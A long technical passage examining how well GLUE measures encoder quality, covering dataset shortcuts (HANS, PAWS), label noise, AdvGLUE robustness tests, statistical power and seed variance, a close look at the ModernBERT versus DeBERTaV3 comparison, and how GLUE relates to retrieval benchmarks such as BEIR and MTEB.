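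MNLI's training set does little to discourage the lexical overlap shortcut, since 2,158 examples support it and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation. The fault doesn't show up in a GLUE score because examples that contradict the shortcut are so rare. They make up less than 0.1% of the training data. If the test set has a similar share, a model that got every such case wrong would lose less than a tenth of a point on MNLI.

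McCoy and colleagues found good evidence that the training data were more at fault than BERT's design. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4. Some of this improvement came from memorising templates. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT often did well on the missing types but scored 0% on some of them. On a separate set of comparison sentences with misleading word overlap, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

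QQP has the same weakness, because Quora users rarely ask two questions that contain the same words but mean different things. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP with identical words in different orders, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model trained on QQP therefore gets few examples from which to learn that "trains from Leeds to York" differs from "trains from York to Leeds".

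To test this, Zhang and colleagues made new pairs from QQP's questions. A program swapped words of the same type, such as two place names, and kept the result if a language model rated it as natural. People then corrected or rejected the sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair meant the same. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on the new pairs. Only 31.3% of the new pairs were paraphrases, so a program that labelled every pair a paraphrase would have scored almost the same as BERT.

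As with HANS, more suitable training data mostly fixed the problem. Adding about 12,000 of the new pairs to QQP's training set raised BERT to 85.0% on the new test pairs and left its QQP accuracy at 90.5%. The same addition raised a simpler model that ignores word order only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT was able to use word order, but it had not learned to do so from QQP alone, and QQP accuracy did not measure whether it did. Two models could get the same score on QQP and differ by more than 50 points on the harder pairs.

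### Whether models use the shortcuts

A model does not necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the data. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains "never", but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that this doesn't show that BERT relies on the word. Similarly, hypothesis-only results show that a classifier can use such clues when it has no premise, but a model that is also given the premise may need them less.

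Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a classifier actually uses surface patterns associated with a label. They used a language model to generate candidate patterns from training examples without their labels, each written as a small program that checks whether a sentence pair has the pattern. Statistical tests then identified the patterns associated with a label. Another language model edited examples to remove each of these patterns while preserving the relation between the two sentences. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label fell after the edit, it had been using the pattern.

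Of ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT used nine. RoBERTa, a 2019 encoder with BERT's design and longer, better-tuned pretraining, used six and was unaffected by patterns associated with contradiction that influenced BERT. On sentiment data, including GLUE's SST-2, the method found no pattern that the models used. The reply is therefore right in principle and seems right in practice for sentiment, but both encoders used most of the shortcuts in MNLI. They also used different ones, so shortcuts probably don't raise every model's score by the same amount.

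Another reply is that later models do better on HANS. BERT's accuracy in 2019 averaged about 55% over the dataset's six parts. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) reports 79.1% for a model based on DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer encoder. The two models also differ in fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't controlled. If the DeBERTa model was right on nearly all the pairs where the shortcut works, as BERT was, its accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut misleads would be about 60%. That would be far above BERT's 4% to 16%, but not much better than guessing.

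Results on HANS also depend on fine-tuning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its HANS accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points by rebalancing the data so that the patterns no longer predicted the label. A failure on HANS may therefore be a fault of one fine-tuned copy of an encoder rather than the encoder itself. GLUE scores call for the same caution because they also come from fine-tuned copies.

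The behaviour of the newest encoders is less clear, because the 2025 and 2026 studies above used BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are all several years old. Shtopko and colleagues tested their 2026 encoder, EdgeCoder, on GLUE, embedding tasks (which use the encoder's vectors to compare texts) and transfer between languages, but not on HANS. Reliance on word overlap could also carry over to RTE, MRPC and STS-B when researchers start those tasks from a model fine-tuned on MNLI.

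### Faults in WNLI, QNLI and QQP

WNLI's development set penalises a model for memorising the training data. In WNLI's pronoun puzzles, changing a word or phrase changes what the pronoun refers to. Take two invented premises:

- Anna beat Maria because she had trained hard.
- Anna lost to Maria because she had trained hard.

"She" is Anna in the first sentence and Maria in the second, so the hypothesis "Anna had trained hard" follows only from the first. If the first pair is in the training set and the second in the development set, a model that has memorised the hypothesis with its label will get the second wrong. Wang and colleagues, who designed GLUE, call this a "data quirk" that makes the development set adversarial.

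WNLI has only 635 training examples, which models memorise quickly. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018), a study of pretraining methods, reports that many models scored below chance on WNLI's development set and that few reached the 56.3% baseline of always predicting the more common label. The researchers replaced the predictions of any model that scored below this baseline with the more common label. Devlin and colleagues did the same for BERT, submitting the more common label for every WNLI test example.

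*Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), which uses GLUE to compare training algorithms, attributes the standard practice of leaving out WNLI to the reversed labels. Nangia and Bowman, however, objected to papers that excused poor results by calling the task broken. People do very well on it, and the experts who wrote the original puzzles deliberately left out the statistical clues that models exploit elsewhere. Nangia and Bowman thought WNLI exposed a real weakness in learning from small datasets.

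Later results partly support both sides. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports that WNLI's sentence-pair format was "challenging to work with". Its researchers instead used a version of the data from SuperGLUE that marks the pronoun and the noun it might refer to, and trained the model to rank the possible nouns. Models could therefore learn to solve the puzzles, but the teams that achieved this had stopped treating WNLI as GLUE's two-label sentence-pair task. The reversed labels are still a fault, because researchers use a development set to choose settings and this one can lead them to choose the wrong ones.

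QNLI had a different fault. According to a footnote in the GLUE paper, researchers could solve the first release "as an easier task", and Wang and colleagues replaced it with a corrected version. The easier task was probably ranking. If a system knows that one of the sentences paired with a question contains the answer, it can compare them and pick the likeliest, without having to judge whether each sentence contains the answer.

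The new release didn't end the practice. In July 2019, *RoBERTa* described recent leaderboard entries that gathered a question's candidate answers from the training data, compared them, and marked only one as correct. RoBERTa's own test submission used this method, but the paper notes that it "significantly simplifies the task" and that the results aren't directly comparable with BERT's. *FreeLB* (2019), which introduces a training method meant to make models more robust, also says that high leaderboard scores on QNLI and WNLI required additional tricks. Comparing candidates inflates some of the leaderboard's QNLI scores from that period, but doesn't affect results from papers that classify each pair separately.

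QQP's fault is the differing mix of labels that lowers F1 scores on its test set. In the training set, 37% of the pairs are duplicates (questions with the same meaning). A worked example shows how F1 can fall when duplicates are rarer, even if accuracy barely changes. Suppose a model finds 81% of the duplicates and wrongly flags 13% of the other pairs:

| Per 1,000 pairs | 370 duplicates | 170 duplicates |
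|---|---|---|
| Duplicates found (TP) | 300 | 138 |
| Duplicates missed (FN) | 70 | 32 |
| Other pairs wrongly flagged (FP) | 82 | 108 |
| Accuracy | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| F1 | 79.8 | 66.3 |

The model recognises duplicates equally well in both columns. F1 falls because duplicates are rarer in the second, so false positives make up a larger share of the pairs the model flags. A test set with about 17% duplicates would account for most of the 16.5-point drop in F1 that Wang and colleagues observed between the development and test sets. The low F1 scores on the official QQP test therefore come mainly from the data and the metric. Encoder papers that report accuracy on the development set avoid the problem.

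### GLUE's own diagnostic set

GLUE has included a test designed to avoid artefacts since its release. Wang and colleagues wrote its diagnostic examples themselves from real sentences in news articles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers. They edited each sentence as little as possible to produce a pair that tests a chosen difficulty, then labelled the pair twice, with each sentence serving once as the premise. The two sentences share most of their words, so word overlap is a poor guide to the answer. Where they could, the team also made several pairs with different labels from one source sentence.

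Each example has tags for the difficulties it tests, in four broad groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. A researcher can therefore see, for example, that a model handles synonyms well but double negation badly, which the GLUE score can't show.

The GLUE team audited the diagnostic set with Gururangan and colleagues' method, training one hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and another on MNLI and testing both on the diagnostic examples. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%. Guessing among the three labels would give 33.3%, and always answering "entailment" would give 42%, so the clues that work in SNLI and MNLI are almost useless on the diagnostic set. The audit can't rule out artefacts peculiar to that set, because neither classifier trained on it. But models tested on it normally learn inference from MNLI, so they can't learn such artefacts either.

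Encoder papers rarely report results on the diagnostic set, probably for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues' dataset card lists only a test split, with 1,104 examples, and the GLUE website scores it. Researchers who report only development scores never submit predictions there. Leaving out the diagnostic results also doesn't affect the GLUE score.

The designers offered the diagnostic set "not as a benchmark" but as a tool for analysing errors and comparing models in detail. They picked the examples by hand, so a score on them doesn't predict how a model will do on ordinary text. They also advised against comparing scores between categories. These are good reasons to leave the diagnostic result out of the average, but they don't explain why papers omit the comparison between models that the designers recommended.

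### AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models still answer correctly after small changes to GLUE's examples. It applies 14 attack methods to five tasks: SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Some methods replace words with synonyms or misspell them, while others rephrase a sentence or add irrelevant text, such as a random web address. The benchmark, known as AdvGLUE, also includes examples that people wrote to expose weaknesses. In one example on its website, *The Adversarial GLUE Benchmark*, misspelling "matching" as "mathcing" in an MNLI premise changes a model's answer from entailment to contradiction.

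The team automatically generated examples against three models (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models) and kept only those that all three misclassified. For attacks on individual words, they discarded examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining example, and the team kept it only if at least four chose the original label. The final test set has 4,978 examples.

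| Model | Ordinary GLUE data | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |

A GLUE score is a poor guide to which of two strong models will perform better on altered text. ELECTRA and DeBERTa are within half a point of each other on GLUE, but ELECTRA is 19 points behind on AdvGLUE. It has the second-lowest score there, despite having the highest on the ordinary data. Training methods designed to make models more robust helped little; the best raised RoBERTa's score from 50.2 to 53.7.

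The drops overstate how fragile the models are in ordinary use, because the team selected generated examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) is an extreme case of such selection. People wrote its examples to fool a model, and in the first round that model gets every test example wrong, which the paper says is "by design". Selection can't fully explain AdvGLUE's results, since ELECTRA wasn't used to choose the examples and still scored below RoBERTa. But ELECTRA's score of 42 doesn't mean that a typing error would make it fail more than half the time.

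Many of the attacks were also invalid as tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators too, but their detailed account supports a lower figure. Filtering removed about 90% of the examples overall, but automatic filters removed 60% to 80% for failing to fool all three models or changing too many words, and neither reason proves that an example is invalid. Of the examples that reached crowdworkers, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed with one another, and another 20% to 30% failed because the workers' label differed from the original. The workers therefore rejected 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, which is still enough to make unfiltered attacks an unreliable test.

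*CLUES* (2021), a benchmark for learning from few examples, rejected automatic attacks of this kind because it found the altered sentences unnatural and typically unreadable, and because any such set depends on the model used to build it. AdvGLUE's human filtering addresses the first objection better than the second. Researchers still use AdvGLUE to compare models. *IM-BERT* (2025), for instance, reports that a modified version of BERT scored 5.4 points higher on it than a closely related one.

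## Wrong labels, small test sets and random variation

Papers often rank encoders by a few tenths of a GLUE point. Differences this small can arise even if neither model is better, because some labels are wrong, the smallest tasks have only a few hundred examples, and fine-tuning the same model twice gives different scores. Two encoders of BERT-base's size probably have to differ by about 1.2 points on the usual eight-task average for a development-set comparison to detect the difference reliably, and by more when variation between fine-tuning runs is included.

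### Disputed labels

Five people labelled each example in MNLI's development and test sets, and the majority label counts as correct. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 examples from the matched development set on which only three of the five people had chosen the majority label. Workers first had to pass a test of five easy examples, which about 40% failed, and the team kept checking them with hidden examples that had clear answers.

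The new majority differed from the old one on 32% of these examples, or about 5% of the whole matched development set. One of the clearest reversals is in SNLI, the older dataset, which the team also relabelled. The premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five people chose "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new labels were "neutral".

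A model that always gave the answer most people would choose would therefore score about 95 on MNLI, not 100. This lowers the maximum eight-task average by about 0.6 points. The true reduction could be larger, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel examples on which four or five people had agreed.

Asking more people to label an example does not always produce a right answer. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. The pairs came from five datasets, including MNLI and one of the competitions that supplied RTE. The average correlation between two raters was only 0.48.

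If people disagreed only through carelessness, their ratings of a pair should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two statistical models to most of the ratings, one with a single peak and one that could have several, and tested which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. The two did equally well on most pairs. Where they differed, the model that could have several peaks nearly always predicted better, so on some pairs people do split into groups that give different ratings.

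Label errors put a firm limit on a model's score only if they are unpredictable. Models can match disputed labels by learning the labellers' habits, as they probably did on QQP and seem to do on CoLA. The large version of DeBERTaV3, a Microsoft encoder, scores 75.3 on CoLA's development set, compared with 71.3 for the linguistics students' vote. The figures come from different samples, but they suggest that a model can predict the labels in linguistics publications at least as well as trained linguists can.

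Unpredictable errors also make models look more alike. Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-label task is wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is a then has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

so any difference between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 5% of labels wrong, a true lead of one point shows up as 0.9. The effect may be larger in practice, because label errors are not spread evenly. Nie and colleagues found that strong models were nearly perfect on examples with high human agreement and barely better than guessing on those with low agreement. Their remaining mistakes, and so much of what separates them, fall on the examples with the least reliable labels.

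### The standard error of a task score

A development set is a sample of the sentences a model might meet. A different sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score even if every label were right. For a model with accuracy p on n examples, the typical size of this sampling error is the standard error:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a model scores 90% on RTE's 277 development examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 277), or 1.8 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the model's accuracy on a very large set of similar examples could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

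Two of the eight tasks need other formulas because their metrics are correlations. For STS-B, the standard error is roughly (1 − r²)/√n, where r is the correlation. For CoLA, about 70% of the sentences are acceptable. If a model makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, then

Matthews correlation = 1 − error rate / (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 1 − error rate / 0.42

Each point of accuracy is therefore worth about 2.4 points of Matthews correlation, and the sampling error grows by the same factor. These are the standard errors for ModernBERT-base:

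| Task | Development examples | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 87.4 | 2.0 |
| MRPC | 408 | 92.2 | 1.3 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 96.0 | 0.7 |
| CoLA | 1,043 | 65.1 | 2.6 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 91.8 | 0.4 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 93.9 | 0.3 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,815 | 89.1 | 0.3 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 92.1 | 0.1 |

CoLA has the largest standard error, although it has almost four times as many examples as RTE. The standard errors for MNLI and QNLI are probably a little too low, because the formula assumes independent examples, and many examples in these tasks share a premise or a question.

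### How often a comparison would detect a real difference

The probability that a statistical test detects a real difference is called its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the power of comparisons on GLUE. They assumed that researchers would use McNemar's test, which ignores every example that both models get right or both get wrong. If only the first model is right on b examples and only the second on c, the test computes

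(b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5% level.

One of their worked examples compares two models on a test set of 500 examples. The models agree on 90% of the examples, and one model is truly 2 points better. A significance test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it did, the observed lead would average about 4 points, because only an exaggerated lead reaches significance on a set that small. With 2,000 examples, the test would detect the difference nearly 80% of the time, and most of the exaggeration would disappear.

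Card and colleagues then estimated the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each GLUE test set could detect with 80% power. They compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result. Most encoder papers use the development sets, so the last column rescales the smallest detectable improvement to their size, given that sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

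| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain | Smallest detectable gain, development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 3.3 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 4.0 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.6 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

The full MRPC and SST-2 test sets were too small to reliably detect the gains that papers typically claimed, and Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring both. The RTE test set was large enough to detect the gains of the time, but its development set is less than a tenth as large. The smallest gain that can be reliably detected is also larger for weaker models, because they disagree with one another more often.

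The same study covered 14 papers that reported GLUE results, most of which did not test for significance. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant. They analysed each task separately and left claims about multiple tasks for later work. An average over eight tasks is more precise than a score on RTE alone, because errors on different tasks partly cancel.

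### What a lucky seed is worth

The standard error describes a fixed, fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning is partly random. A number called the seed determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order in which the model sees the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks, varying only these two random choices. They ran every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders on each of the three small tasks, and used 15 of each on SST-2.

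| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, better of two earlier published scores | 90.7 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 |
| BERT, best of all seeds | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| Gain | 0.7 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa, published score | 90.9 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| Standard deviation across BERT runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 |

With the best random seeds, BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on MRPC and almost as high on CoLA, although RoBERTa had better pretraining. The gains on the four tasks add up to 15 points, which alone would raise an eight-task average by 1.9 points. The best score kept rising with more runs, up to the largest number the team tried.

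The standard deviations in the last row overstate the variation a careful researcher would see. On the three small tasks, some runs failed outright and scored about the same as always giving the most common label, and a researcher would notice those runs and repeat them. The gains from the best seeds are harder to dismiss because they come from runs that worked. But Dodge and colleagues chose the best runs by their development scores and reported those same scores, so part of each gain is luck that would not carry over to new examples.

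A hyperparameter sweep involves the same kind of luck, because each combination of settings is a new random run. Suppose ModernBERT's 48 combinations on RTE were all equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 48 would then score about 2.2 points above the average, which would add almost 0.3 to the GLUE score. In practice, some settings are better than others, so part of the gain from a sweep is real, but the development score alone isn't enough to determine how much.

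Some researchers now average several runs. *MaBERT* (Kim and Park, 2026) reports means and standard deviations over five seeds for an encoder that combines two types of layer. It compares eight ways of arranging the layers, using models that had completed a tenth of their pretraining. On RTE, the means ranged from 56.1 to 60.2, but the standard deviation for each arrangement was about 3 points, so five runs are too few to rank most of them. On QQP, the standard deviation was at most 0.4.

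Qiang, Zhang and Xie (2024) also ran five seeds in *BiLoRA*, where they tested a fine-tuning method that updates only a small number of added weights. If the spreads they list are standard deviations and the tasks vary independently, the average of eight single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.3 for the larger one. Park and colleagues used full fine-tuning to repeat the GLUE evaluation of two Ettin encoders. Both averages came within 0.2 points of the published ones, although the RTE score differed by 1.1 points for the larger model.

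This agreement shows that a GLUE average is fairly repeatable on the same examples. It doesn't measure sampling error, because both teams used the same 277 RTE pairs. Averaging over many seeds reduces the variation between training runs, but it doesn't reduce sampling error either.

### ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3

Warner and colleagues reported that ModernBERT-base averaged 88.4 on GLUE, compared with 88.1 for DeBERTaV3-base. They presented it as the first encoder to beat DeBERTaV3-base on the benchmark since that model's release in 2021. They called the result surprising because Microsoft had trained DeBERTaV3 by replaced-token detection, which researchers thought better for tasks like GLUE's than masked language modelling. Two years later, Shtopko and colleagues still listed the same two averages together.

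The 88.1 average for DeBERTaV3-base originates in *AdaLoRA* (2023), which proposes another parameter-efficient fine-tuning method and includes ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline, averaged over five seeds. Qiang and colleagues copied that baseline, and Warner and colleagues took it from them for the ModernBERT paper. The task scores in *AdaLoRA* average 88.1 only if QQP is scored as the mean of its accuracy and F1, but ModernBERT's average uses accuracy alone. Using accuracy for QQP and matched accuracy for MNLI raises DeBERTaV3's average to 88.25. ModernBERT's scores average 88.45, which *NeoBERT* (2025) rounds up to 88.5, so its lead under the same scoring is 0.2 points rather than 0.3.

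The standard error of an average of eight independent scores is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₈²) / 8

where SE₁ to SE₈ are the standard errors of the tasks. For ModernBERT-base this gives 0.45 points. CoLA, RTE and MRPC together hold less than 3% of the development examples but account for about 94% of the sum under the root. DeBERTaV3-base has a similar standard error. If researchers had tested the two models on separate samples, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 0.65.

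They used the same examples, which makes the comparison more precise. If RTE's 277 pairs happen to be unusually hard, both models lose points and the difference between them hardly changes. Only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If these make up a share d of the n examples, and the accuracies differ by δ, then

standard error of the difference = √[(d − δ²) / n]

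Calculating d exactly requires both models' individual predictions, which the published tables do not contain. Card and colleagues offer a way to estimate it. From the test predictions of ten strong models, they found that the share of examples on which two models agree is roughly

0.41 + 0.58 × (lower accuracy) − 0.47 × (difference in accuracy)

On RTE, ModernBERT scored 87.4 and DeBERTaV3 83.8, so the estimated agreement is 88%. The models would then differ on about 34 of the 277 pairs. ModernBERT got about ten more pairs right, so it was right on roughly 22 of the 34 and DeBERTaV3 on 12. McNemar's formula gives 10²/34, or 2.9, which is below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so even this 3.6-point lead is not statistically significant.

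The same method gives the standard errors below. The CoLA figure comes from converting the correlations to accuracy and back. The STS-B figure is based on the assumption that using the same examples reduces the standard error about as much as it does on the other tasks.

| Task | ModernBERT-base | DeBERTaV3-base | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 87.4 | 83.8 | +3.6 | 2.1 |
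| MRPC | 92.2 | 89.5 | +2.7 | 1.4 |
| SST-2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | +0.4 | 0.7 |
| STS-B | 91.8 | 91.6 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| QNLI | 93.9 | 94.0 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| QQP | 92.1 | 92.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| MNLI (matched) | 89.1 | 89.9 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| CoLA | 65.1 | 69.2 | −4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average | 88.45 | 88.25 | +0.2 | 0.45 |

Testing both models on the same examples cuts the standard error of the difference from 0.65 to 0.45 points, but ModernBERT's lead is still less than half of that. The 95% range runs from DeBERTaV3 being 0.7 points better to ModernBERT being 1.1 points better, so GLUE cannot reliably detect a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points between them. Detecting a true gap of 0.2 points with 80% power would take about 39 times as many examples in every task, which means nearly 11,000 for RTE.

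The calculation covers only sampling error, and the other sources of error weaken the case that ModernBERT leads. Its scores are the best of a sweep, whereas DeBERTaV3's are means of five runs. The two differences that are largest relative to sampling error, on MNLI and QQP, both favour DeBERTaV3, although variation between seeds could explain the one on QQP. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), which describes a rival family of encoders, also reports a lower average for ModernBERT-base, 87.5, from an independent evaluation. About a third of the drop comes from QQP, where the paper appears to use F1, but the other tasks lower the average by 0.6 points.

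The scores do support the weaker claim that ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 are about equally good on GLUE. This is still a useful result for ModernBERT, because Warner and colleagues found that it processes short texts about twice as fast as DeBERTaV3 and does far better on search.

Other comparisons between recent encoders are similarly close. Weller and colleagues report that their 150M Ettin encoder improves on ModernBERT-base, scoring 88.9 against 88.4. They used ModernBERT's evaluation setup, which makes the scores easier to compare, but the lead is only about one standard error. EdgeCoder's 2.5-point lead over the 32M Ettin encoder is several times larger than sampling error and random seeds would be likely to produce, even though about 1.9 of those points come from RTE and CoLA, the two noisiest tasks.

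## What the tasks leave out and how the average weights them

Even an exact GLUE score would measure only how well a model handles short English sentences after fine-tuning. Encoders are also used for many other tasks, especially search, and a model with a high GLUE score can perform poorly on them. The average also gives some tasks far more influence than others, so a training method that mainly helps one task can look like a general improvement.

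### How people use encoders

Warner and colleagues describe search as one of the most common uses of encoders. In late 2024, over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were encoders for retrieval, or finding the documents relevant to a query. Many chatbots depend on retrieval to find passages for the language model to draw on. Developers also use encoders to mark names in text (named-entity recognition), catch toxic prompts, and filter pretraining data for larger models.

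GLUE's tasks contain no long documents or code, and none requires a model to search a collection or label individual words. Seven of the nine tasks compare two texts, and four are inference tasks. Without WNLI, the counts are six and three out of eight. Park and colleagues cut GLUE inputs off at 128 tokens, a sixty-fourth of ModernBERT's 8,192-token limit.

A narrow test could still predict performance elsewhere. Park and colleagues compare eight encoders of up to 200 million parameters on GLUE and other benchmarks, which gives 28 pairs of models. The table shows how often the model with the higher GLUE score also did better on each of the other benchmarks.

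| Benchmark | What the model must do | Same order as on GLUE | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two chatbot answers | 23 | 5 |
| LongEmbed | Search long documents | 22 | 6 |
| BEIR | Search mostly short documents | 21 | 6 |
| RAR-b (code) | Find code that solves a problem | 21 | 7 |
| Few-NERD | Mark names of 66 types | 17 | 11 |
| MultiCoNER v2 | Mark names of 33 types in lower-case text | 13 | 14 |

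Among the eight models, those with higher GLUE scores were usually better at search, but GLUE scores predicted the order on MultiCoNER no better than chance. NomicBERT has the lowest GLUE score, 84.0, and the highest MultiCoNER score.

Much of the agreement between GLUE and the search benchmark BEIR comes from the three newest models, ModernBERT, Ettin and UltraBERT, which are at or near the top of both. Among the other five encoders, only five of the ten possible pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks. One large exception among bigger models is NeoBERT, which beats BERT-large on GLUE by 89.0 to 85.2 but loses to it on RewardBench by 57.6 to 62.6.

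### The case against so many sentence pairs

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that the choice of tasks can decide which kind of model looks best. They use GLUE as an example because most of its tasks match one text against another. This suits models that read both texts at once. Such a model can compare "trains from Leeds to York" with "trains from York to Leeds" word by word. A model that turns each text into a vector separately can't use the other text to determine which details to keep. A high score may therefore reflect the input format as well as the encoder's ability to represent text.

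To search a million documents, a system that encodes the query and each document together would have to run the encoder a million times for every query. If it stores a vector for each document in advance, it needs only one run per query, followed by quick comparisons between vectors. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different but equally reasonable choice of tasks might have encouraged other designs, such as pretrained convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows.

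"The Benchmark Lottery" tests how the choice of tasks affects model rankings, though on SuperGLUE rather than GLUE. It recalculates the average score of about 55 models for every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of the same design, so some of this variation is probably noise between models that perform almost equally well.

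When two models are close on GLUE, leaving out one task can change which model leads. ModernBERT-base leads DeBERTaV3-base by 0.2 points on average across the usual eight tasks. Without CoLA it would lead by 0.8, and without RTE it would trail by 0.3.

There are good reasons to let models read both sentences of a pair together, as GLUE does. Its designers allowed this because SentEval, the earlier benchmark, forbade it and so excluded the best systems. Developers also use this format in re-ranking, where a fast system finds a few candidates and a slower model reads each one alongside the query. All the encoders in current comparisons can read pairs together, so the format doesn't favour one encoder over another in the way it favours encoders over a different architecture. GLUE still doesn't directly measure how well a model represents a single text as a vector, and encoders differ enormously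 in this ability.

### BEIR and MTEB

Two other benchmarks test these vectors. One is BEIR, a set of search datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. Researchers usually fine-tune the encoder on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages, and then test it on 15 of the BEIR datasets. Encoder papers commonly report the average score.

BEIR's metric, nDCG@10, rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. If relᵢ is the relevance of the document in position i, then

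DCG = rel₁/log₂2 + rel₂/log₂3 + … + rel₁₀/log₂11

and nDCG@10 is this sum divided by the highest value that any ordering could achieve. If a query has only one relevant document, the system scores 1 for placing it first, 0.5 for placing it third and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten. Papers multiply the average by 100.

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is broader. Its English part has 56 datasets covering seven kinds of task, including search, clustering, classification and judging similarity. An encoder needs further training before its vectors are useful for this. For *NeoBERT*, researchers gave every encoder the same 2,000 steps of contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. For a query q with a matching document d⁺, the quantity to minimise is

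loss = −log [ e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / (e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q, d⁻)/τ)) ]

where s measures how similar two vectors are, the sum runs over non-matching documents d⁻, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

The table compares five encoders of similar size. The first three columns of scores come from Warner and colleagues and the last from *NeoBERT*.

| Encoder | GLUE | BEIR, one vector per text | BEIR, one vector per token | MTEB |
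|---|---|---|---|---|
| NomicBERT | 84.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 | 47.1 |
| BERT-base | 84.7 | 38.9 | 49.0 | 48.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.4 | 37.7 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 88.1 | 20.2 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| ModernBERT-base | 88.4 | 41.6 | 51.3 | 45.0 |

DeBERTaV3 scores 3.4 points higher than BERT on GLUE, but only about half as high as BERT on BEIR when each text is represented by a single vector. In seven of the ten pairs of models, the model with the higher GLUE score has the lower MTEB score.

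Results on these benchmarks also depend on how the models are fine-tuned. ModernBERT beats BERT on BEIR, but in the *NeoBERT* comparison it scores 21.0 on MTEB's search tasks, against 28.3 for BERT. That comparison fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps, which may favour models whose vectors need little adjustment. DeBERTaV3's weakness is much better established, because it came last by a wide margin in both studies.

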